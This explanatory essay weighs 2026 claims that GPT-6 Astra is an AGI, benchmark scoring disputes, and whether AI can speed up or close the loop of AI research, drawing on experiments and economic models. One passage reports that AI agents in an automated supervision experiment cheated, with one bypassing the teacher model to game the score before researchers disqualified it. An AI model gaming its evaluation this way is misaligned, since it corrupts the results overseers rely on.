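The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, tried to check the claims against tests that researchers had already proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. (The Next Web reported that Brockman had used one of OpenAI's definitions, "generally smarter than humans", which is too vague to test.) The Society also stressed that no test is generally accepted. Proposals go back to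 Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

Astra's results depended heavily on the test. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had run some of the other proposed tests on Astra, and for the imitation game the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

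The Society also raised the problem of deciding what counts as one system. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had generated the proposed proof, and that the company had then used Astra to formalise and verify it. When the Society wrote, outside experts had not yet settled whether the proof was correct. Even if it is correct, only Astra's part of the work should count in judging whether Astra is an AGI, although all of it would count in judging what OpenAI's technology can do.

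### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman had drawn attention to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised as 99.9%. The benchmark comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that builds on François Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and people can solve all of them.

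ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from what the software around the model, called a harness, keeps between one request and the next. In the standard harness, which produced the lower score, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses the history when it gets long, so Astra can build on work it has already done.

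The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. With both harnesses on the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. On a low setting, they were 17.5% and 98.0%. Once Astra could keep its reasoning, the amount of reasoning hardly affected its score. Keeping its reasoning also let it use 49% fewer tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes, on the games it solved with both harnesses.

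Both scores are defensible. ARC Prize uses the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the people who set the human baseline could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The setup that keeps Astra's reasoning is therefore probably better for testing whether it learns new games as well as people do, while the standard harness is better for comparing it with a rival model.

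With its reasoning preserved, Astra also beat the human baseline for efficiency, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating humans from AI, and it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Yet it did not declare Astra an AGI, and it had warned when it launched the benchmark that a full score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of what people learn to do has neither. A system that solves every game may therefore still have gaps elsewhere, even though failing a game that ordinary people can solve does reveal one.

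### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist whose cooking test came up earlier, agreed that the result was impressive but no proof of AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that he expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. He preferred a list of ten tasks he had bet on with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. As far as Marcus knew on the day of Astra's release, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

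Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms in December 2024. If AI systems can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. They divide the tasks into three groups:

- **Four that ordinary adults might manage:** following the plot of a new film, doing the same for a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
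- **Two that need an expert:** writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **Four at the limit of human ability:** writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The bet allows some tailoring to each task, but ten separate programs would not count. The two men left out physical tasks such as cooking, partly because hardware is hard to predict and partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. These reasons make sense for a bet but have little to do with what general intelligence is.

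A system that completed every task in the first two groups would have six successes and still need two from the last group. Almost no human would pass by that rule. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, makes a related complaint that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. It also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since he helped write the ten-domain definition and then turned to the bet. But the bet is ten months older than that definition, so he didn't invent it to keep Astra from qualifying as AGI.

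The complaint about difficulty is fairer, but Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality, not that a system with fewer must lack it. Their list could help confirm that a very capable system is an AGI, but it is a poor way to show that a system isn't one.

### The case for scoring anyway

Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of the criticism of their total. They call weighting the ten domains equally one reasonable choice among many, and warn that the total "could be misleading". They note that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten domain scores along with the total.

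This is a good defence, because people who disagree about every weight can still see from the table that GPT-5 had a serious problem with memory. GPT-5 also did at least as well as GPT-4 in each of the ten domains, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The scores are therefore much better evidence of progress between 2023 and 2025 than of the distance left to AGI.

But the domain scores are also totals, and can hide as much as the overall score. GPT-5 got 4 out of 10 for both working memory and memory retrieval. In working memory, it got full marks for text but only one point out of four for images and video, which would worry a film editor. In retrieval, it did fairly well at producing ideas quickly but got nothing for avoiding made-up facts, which would worry a law firm. The defence therefore works best for the individual abilities at the bottom of the scheme, and only for those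 the scheme lists. The list leaves out physical skills and most professional know-how.

A perfect AGI score could be the wrong threshold for recursive self-improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all of AI research without human input, and they say such types of AI can arrive before or after AGI. Being unable to hear would lower a system's AGI score by ten points, as would being unable to remember last week's experiments. The memory problem might make the system a much worse researcher, but a system that couldn't hear might be no worse at designing neural networks.

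## Which skills a system needs to improve AI

An AI system that couldn't hear might still do AI research well, but claim 2 of the rival argument is much stronger. Under that claim, a system could be very good at AI research and still be clearly worse than capable humans at many other things. Whether that is plausible depends on what AI research involves.

### The steps of the research cycle

Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices that the training data contains many near-identical web pages. She suspects that training on the same text repeatedly wastes computing power, so she proposes keeping one copy of each page. She writes a program that removes the duplicates, then trains two small models, one on the original data and one on the cleaned data. The second model scores two points higher on a benchmark. She has to work out whether the difference could be luck, and whether to try the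 filter on a larger model, improve it or drop it.

| Step | What it takes | When a mistake usually shows |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | Knowledge of the field; a sense of what would matter if it worked | After months, or never |
| Propose an idea | Knowledge of earlier attempts; reasoning | When the experiment ends |
| Write the code | Programming; some mathematics | Within minutes or hours |
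| Run the experiment | Operating computers; fixing faults; keeping track of what has happened | Within hours or days |
| Read the result | Statistics; suspicion of one's own errors | Often only when someone repeats the work |
| Decide what to do next | Planning; knowing when to give up | After weeks or months |

None of these steps requires hearing, cooking, following the plot of a film, comforting a patient or arguing a case in court. Vision helps with reading charts, but a program can supply the underlying numbers. Somebody has to build the chips and data centres, but an AI system can improve software without being able to build them.

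AI research is one job among hundreds, but it looks less narrow if "abilities" means basic mental faculties rather than occupations. It draws heavily on seven of the ten domains in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition: knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, and the storage and retrieval of long-term memories. A system could therefore do AI research well without knowing anything about most professions, but it could hardly do so with weak reasoning or a bad memory.

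The last column of the table matters because reinforcement learning suits the steps where a computer can catch mistakes quickly. Choosing a problem suits it less well, because a bad choice may waste a year, and even then nobody finds out what a better one would have produced.

### Self-improvement without full generality

The idea that a system could start improving itself while still weak is more than twenty years old. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) used the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He expected a seed AI to work on small parts of itself at first, with programmers supplying clear measures of success. He also thought that an unusually strong ability to learn or self-improve would tend to raise a mind's other abilities, which is an early version of claim 4.

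But Yudkowsky thought that a seed AI would still need general intelligence, and wrote that it is "not a workaround that avoids the challenge of general intelligence". In his theory, intelligence comes from many specialised parts working together, so a seed AI needs all of them, even if the result is at first a "complete but imbecilic mind". He suspected that specialised AI could not reach human performance even in most single fields. A seed AI would thus be general from the start but far below human level, much like a system with breadth but low performance on Morris and colleagues' scale.

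In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model of AI development that doesn't rely on a single mind. In this model, which he called Comprehensive AI Services, AI systems are tools that perform tasks, and AI research is a collection of tasks. Developers automate these tasks one by one, perhaps with one tool that suggests network designs, another that prepares data and a third that tests the results. As they do, each hour of human work produces more progress, and people move from technical work to describing what they want and judging what they get.

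No single tool has to be general. If there is no tool for reading X-rays, the development tools can make one, and each new tool makes the collection more general. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of workshop slides, sums this up as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI".

Drexler also argued that anyone able to build a general agent that improves itself must already have AI that is very good at developing AI. They could use that AI to speed up ordinary research first, and would have good reason to, since ordinary research is easier to inspect and control. On this view, AI research accelerates before a self-improving general agent exists, if anyone ever builds one.

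One language model can now write code, summarise papers and draft a lawyer's letter, so AI companies do not use a separate narrow tool for each research task. But they organise the work in a way that is closer to Drexler's model, with many copies of the language model working on separate pieces while people set tasks and check results. Drexler's model therefore shows how a loop could run without a general agent, but current practice is poor evidence that narrow tools would be enough. The systems that now speed up AI research are broad and uneven, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

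In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined advanced AI by its effect on research rather than its design. He coined the acronym PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", for AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be one system or many, whether or not anyone would call it AGI. It requires more than claim 2 does, because it includes chemistry and medicine as well as AI.

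### The experiments in *When AI builds itself*

Anthropic's June 2026 report contains evidence about several steps of the research cycle. Its best-known finding is that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code. These figures count only code that went into production. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

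Line counts don't measure quality, and Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Many of its staff, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June. Engineers still directed and reviewed the work.

A second test covers a small research loop. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how slow the starting code was, and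 cautions against expecting real training runs to become 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code, and it shows a very large improvement at a task where the goal and scoring method were fixed in advance.

A third experiment gave the agents more freedom. It concerned a problem in AI safety, which is how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, as people may one day have to do with AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model acts as a teacher and labels the training examples, sometimes wrongly. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the strong model, the student, achieves:

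$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

The ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, recovering 23% of the gap between them would give the student about 65%, and recovering 97% would give it about 79%.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed and tested their own ideas, sharing their findings on a forum. They recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

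The comparison favours the agents in some ways. They worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for a week, and started with the researchers' code for the existing methods. They could also submit unlimited answers to a server that returned their scores.

The results carried over only partly to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming, while their second-best worked on mathematics but made programming worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the more successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Some agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored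 the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry. The research problem they chose was unusually easy to automate because it has a single objective score.

The last experiment tested how well models choose what to do next. In real sessions where Anthropic's researchers were investigating an open-ended problem with Claude, Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 was judged to have the better idea 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

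Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, which made a good score easier to get. In the same test on 127 moments when the person's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If every moment in research were one of these two kinds, a model that won 64% of the first and 20% of the second would beat people overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions were bad. The improvement between models is better evidence than the 64% itself, but it is about 17 more wins out of 129, as judged by a Claude model.

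### Whether the missing part is the one that matters

People chose the problem and the scoring rule in both the speed test and the supervision experiment. Anthropic acknowledges the objection that these choices are the most important part of the work. Choosing a problem requires knowing what would be useful, why earlier attempts failed and what other people are likely to solve anyway. Judging a result requires enough common sense to notice when a number is implausibly good. If these skills depend on general intelligence, claim 2 is false, and AI without general intelligence will remain an assistant.

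Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found some support for this objection in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help. But the researchers who wrote the original papers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

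The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents went wrong after they had results. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other had to find a way to detect when new data differs from the data a model was built for. It tried a few signals, gave up on them and argued that no such signal could work, which its grader called "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, and the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

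The study covers only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way when it repeated one of the tasks, but developers have released stronger models since. Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

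*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on a smaller part of the job. Each model read a recent paper, proposed five cheap follow-up experiments and ranked them by how worthwhile they were. Separate agents then ran every experiment. Of 415 proposals, AI judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The models' first choice was the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke could not show that choosing it was better than choosing the experiment the model had written down first. With only seven papers, the test could have missed a modest ability to choose. Two of the judges were also among the six models tested.

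*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and turned them into finished papers without human research input. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty and generality low. Companies seem to be cautious about letting AI choose what to research. Kanke cites a 2026 assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which found no sign that any of four leading AI companies let agents decide its research priorities or spending.

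Anthropic replies that Claude is already good at the incremental work done between big ideas. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, each researcher can direct far more work than before. Anthropic also suggests that AI may lack this judgement only for a while, as it once lacked the ability to explain jokes.

Quantity may also replace judgement. The nine agents in the supervision experiment didn't need to know which ideas were good, because they could try many and keep the ones that scored well. This works only when experiments take little time and compute and the score is trustworthy. It would be impractical for choosing among training runs that each take weeks on tens of thousands of chips, and the failure on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that success in small experiments may not carry over.

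The dispute therefore depends partly on how much of AI research consists of improving a known score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies fits that description. If nearly all of it does, the failures they found would hardly slow the self-improvement loop. But those failures would matter a great deal if the remaining work includes the decisions that determine whether the rest is worth doing.

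Training might improve the models' judgement, but only if something can tell good judgement from bad. In the experiments of Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later raised. That looks promising, but the two papers were bad, so reviewers that reject everything would also have been right about them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish checking whether a piece of research is any good from deciding what deserves checking. Better automatic judges could help with the checking, but they would not solve the problem of deciding what to check.

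It is also unclear whether good judgement about AI research requires general intelligence in the everyday sense. Someone may be excellent at judging experiments but poor at judging restaurants or people. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed because they lost track of time, forgot their instructions and gave up on good ideas too early, not because they knew too little about law or cooking. Those faults would have spoiled their work in almost any long project. This partly supports the objection, because an AI researcher does seem to need memory, planning and self-criticism, which are useful nearly everywhere. But it gives no reason to think that AI must match people across hundreds of occupations before it can improve itself.

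### How much of the loop the AI must do

OpenAI, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in the systems of mid-2026. That is compatible with Anthropic's view that it had not begun, since Anthropic reserves the term for the full version. It helps to separate three arrangements:

- **AI assists.** People do the research and use AI for pieces of it, such as writing a function or summarising a paper.
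- **AI does most of the work under human direction.** People choose the goals and judge the results, while agents design and run the experiments. The supervision experiment was of this kind.
- **The loop is closed.** AI systems choose the problems, do the work, check it and train their successors, with no human work needed.

In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues use a similar scale, based on who checks each improvement. They also make a distinction that the scale leaves out, between systems that improve against a fixed outside measure, such as a set of programming problems, and systems that can also change the measure and the method of improvement. Nearly all the papers concern the first kind. A program that adjusts its own settings overnight to raise a test score is a closed loop in a sense, but it can't do anything beyond raising that score.

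*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a classification by Roman Yampolskiy that depends on this second distinction. In weak recursive self-improvement, a system gets better within a fixed design, and the gains shrink. In strong recursive self-improvement, the system also gets better at making improvements. Anthropic's test instead concerns who makes the improvements.

Whether people are involved may also be a poor guide to how fast AI improves itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines "operational closure" as the share of the possible gain from better AI that comes back as more productive research. This share can be high even when people take part, if they check and adopt the AI's work efficiently. For example, if a company's agents did everything except approve new training runs, and a committee approved each run in an afternoon, the loop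 would run almost as fast as it would without people.

In November 2026, Salvaggio asked what the "self" is, which makes the term even harder to define. In the supervision experiment, agents based on Claude improved the training of Qwen, a small model from a different company. If the "self" is the model that does the work, no model improved itself in this experiment. If it is a whole company, including its staff and computers, AI companies were improving themselves long before their models could write code. Drexler thought that automated research would consist of loosely connected activities that together advance the technology, with no single place where "self"-improvement happened.

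Salvaggio worries that a loop made of copies of one model will lack variety. He compares it to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when they gave all nine agents the same open instructions. The agents soon settled on a few approaches and made less progress, although they still recovered nearly three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data, kept their approaches varied. The agents therefore needed outside help to keep exploring, unless the "self" being improved includes the people who chose the starting points.

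## How missing skills limit the speed of research

An AI system may do most of the research cycle very fast and still leave people a step that takes as long as it ever did. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out a similar problem with adding processors to a computer, which speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. Engineers call the resulting formula Amdahl's law:

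$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Here f is the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and s is how many times faster AI does it. Suppose a project takes people ten weeks, and AI can do nine weeks of that work 100 times faster. Those nine weeks shrink to less than a day, but the remaining work still takes people a week. The whole project takes about 1.1 weeks, so the speed-up is about 9.

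| Share of the work automated | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Speed-up if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | No limit |

The last few skills therefore matter most. If a company has automated 90% of its research, making the AI another ten times faster would raise the research speed-up only from 9.2 times to 9.9 times, while teaching it half of the remaining tasks would raise it to almost 17 times.

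A bottleneck can still allow very fast progress. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking AI's work is the final bottleneck, and that even if AI does 99% of the execution, the remaining 1% of human oversight would prevent runaway growth. But by Amdahl's law, that 1% would cap the speed-up at 100, which is enough to do a year's research in less than four days.

Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can replace the missing step, but researchers can often get by with somewhat less of one resource by using more of another.

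### Labour and computing power

AI research needs labour, from people or AI systems, and it needs compute for experiments. A team that is short of chips can think harder about which experiments to run. A team that is short of people can run lots of experiments and see what works. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity formula:

$$Y = \left[a\,C^{\rho} + (1-a)\,L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

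- Y is research output.
- C is compute and L is labour.
- a is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

Economists estimate σ from how buyers react to prices. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers, and companies respond by using about 5% more compute per researcher, σ is about 0.5. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements. At zero, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, like butter and margarine. At exactly 1, the formula simplifies to the Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is C to the power a times L to the power 1 − a.

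The next table shows what happens to research output if labour grows but compute stays fixed, with equal weights on the two.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. Adding labour shrinks only the second term, so output stays below 1/0.5, or 2.

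If labour rises tenfold, output with an elasticity of 1 is less than twice the output with an elasticity of 0.5. If labour rises a thousandfold, output would be 32 with an elasticity of 1 but only 2 with an elasticity of 0.5. A bottleneck could therefore be hard to detect while AI's contribution is modest, yet become decisive later.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before. In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out what that implies about labour uplift, which is how many times more work researchers do with AI than without it.

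He divided a researcher's job into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. He assumed that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. Under these assumptions, the Cobb-Douglas function gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

One might expect this figure to depend heavily on the elasticity between code and the rest of the job, but it hardly does:

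| Elasticity | Implied speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

This is because researchers decide how much code to write. If code is of little use without more of everything else, sensible researchers spend less time on it. They would then write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free most of their day for the bottleneck. If code can replace other work, they code nearly all day, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same output. The larger speed-up in the first case and code's ability to replace other work in the second almost cancel when output rises about eightfold, but they would not cancel as closely if it had risen 50-fold.

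Kwa also used the figure to rule out strong bottlenecks. At an elasticity of zero, researchers who spent their time sensibly would at most have doubled their code. At 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times faster and take up only 3.5% of their time, which he finds implausible. In another version of the model, AI helps more with low-stakes code than with important code, and the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate is 2.5.

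All of this assumes that researchers write code only when it is the best use of their time. They may also write it because it has become fun, or because they overestimate how much time AI saves them. In an early-2025 METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Ten programmers in the same trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If AI has made Anthropic's code longer by a factor in the middle of that range, the uplift is only about 2. Some of the new code may also be barely useful, such as a program that draws a diagram of a project's tasks.

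Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him. One of them, Nate Rush, accepts that researchers may be twice as productive but thinks Kwa relied too much on a single number. If AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and about half of the code is nearly worthless, useful code has risen only about 2.5 times. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. But Kwa also assumes that AI helps only with code, which is probably too pessimistic. If it also made everything else 1.3 times faster, his estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

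*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies record how their researchers spend their time. If Anthropic published those figures, outsiders could see which row of the table fits best, though they would still need to find out how much of the code was worth writing.

Labour uplift is also usually larger than the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI improves than it would without AI's help. Kwa converts one to the other with a Cobb-Douglas function from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45. An uplift of 2.8 then makes research about 1.8 times faster, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. This is compatible with what Anthropic said in April 2026, that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress.

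But the conversion assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and compute. If the elasticity were 0.5, the same uplift would make research only about 1.6 times faster, and no amount of AI labour could make it more than 2.2 times faster. Kwa's argument about code can't rule out the lower elasticity, because it concerns two kinds of labour rather than labour and compute.

### Weak links

Economists who study growth have reasons to expect bottlenecks. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls the slow steps weak links. His example, repeated in a summary on the blog Conversable Economist (2026), is the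 space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although many other parts worked.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while output of all the others stayed the same:

$$\text{output gain} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here s is the automated tasks' share of the economy, and σ, which must be below 1, is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would therefore raise total output by only about 2%. If machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of the economy, and the elasticity were 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth.

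Jones and Tonetti also estimated that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they used, they would have lost 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023. Most of the benefit of automation came from giving machines more tasks, since machines improve faster than people do. The percentage is uncertain, partly because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks businesses had automated, a step they call "heroic".

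Their model of the future includes a self-improvement loop, in which automation produces more ideas and the ideas allow more automation. If automation continues as in the past, the loop makes incomes in 2060 only 13% higher than they would be under steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth becomes explosive around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

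These results may not carry over to AI research. Much of the economy consists of work such as nursing and repairing roofs, while an AI researcher does nearly everything at a computer. The elasticity of 0.3 also comes from studies of the wider economy. Another economist, Benjamin Jones, has studied the research process itself, which is a closer parallel. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports his argument that steps that are hard to improve limit how much AI can help produce ideas. In AI research, the obvious candidates for such steps are choosing problems and judging results.

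### Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet made a broader argument against the idea that a seed AI slightly better than people at general problem-solving would soon far surpass human intelligence. His evidence was that existing self-improving systems don't improve explosively. The largest is civilisation, which uses its knowledge and tools to produce more of both. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's claim that such systems run into "contingent bottlenecks, diminishing returns, and counter-reactions". Chollet argued that they tend to improve in a straight line or along an S-shaped curve that levels off, and he expected this to continue in the age of AI.

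Chollet aimed his argument at a machine that is already general. A system with uneven skills would have at least as many bottlenecks, so his argument, if it is sound, also counts against the rival argument.

The comparison with civilisation is the weak point of the argument. Science gives people better instruments, but each generation of scientists has much the same brains as the last. If AI systems did the research, the researchers themselves would improve, and a company could run more copies of them. That would remove one of the limits on civilisation's progress, although experiments would still take time and good ideas might still become harder to find.

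Whether progress looks "roughly linear" also depends on what one measures. The number of transistors in a computer has grown exponentially for decades, while living standards have grown far more slowly. Crivello thinks civilisation has already "gone exponential". Yudkowsky replied to Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), but he aimed only to show that Chollet's arguments were invalid. Showing this would not prove that an explosion is possible.

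### Whether labour can replace compute

Past progress in general is weak evidence about whether a shortage of chips would hold back AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research directly. In their model, if the elasticity is above 1, better AI labour could produce an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips, provided that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, the gain from extra labour has an upper limit, and an explosion would require each improvement in algorithms to make further ones much easier. They think this is implausible, because if improvements did build on each other that strongly, human researchers alone could have produced an explosion.

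The data cover wages, staff numbers, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. In the simpler version of the model, this implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that labour and compute are good substitutes.

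The other version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models instead of raw compute. Those models grew so quickly that these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version, ten times as many researchers would achieve no more than before if the number of large experiments stayed the same.

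Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had little information about how much compute went to research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They admit this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which particularly weakens the second estimate. The first is also fragile, because it fell to 0.89, below the key threshold of 1, when they calculated compute prices differently. They nevertheless describe their checks as giving similar results.

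Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call these findings inconclusive. They also cite a later estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. If that estimate used the same categories, research compute was about nine times training compute rather than a third of it.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measuring how much progress they make. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers said that doubling either alone would achieve almost nothing but doubling both would help a great deal, labour and compute would probably be close complements.

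AI labour also needs chips, and a chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Ways around a bottleneck

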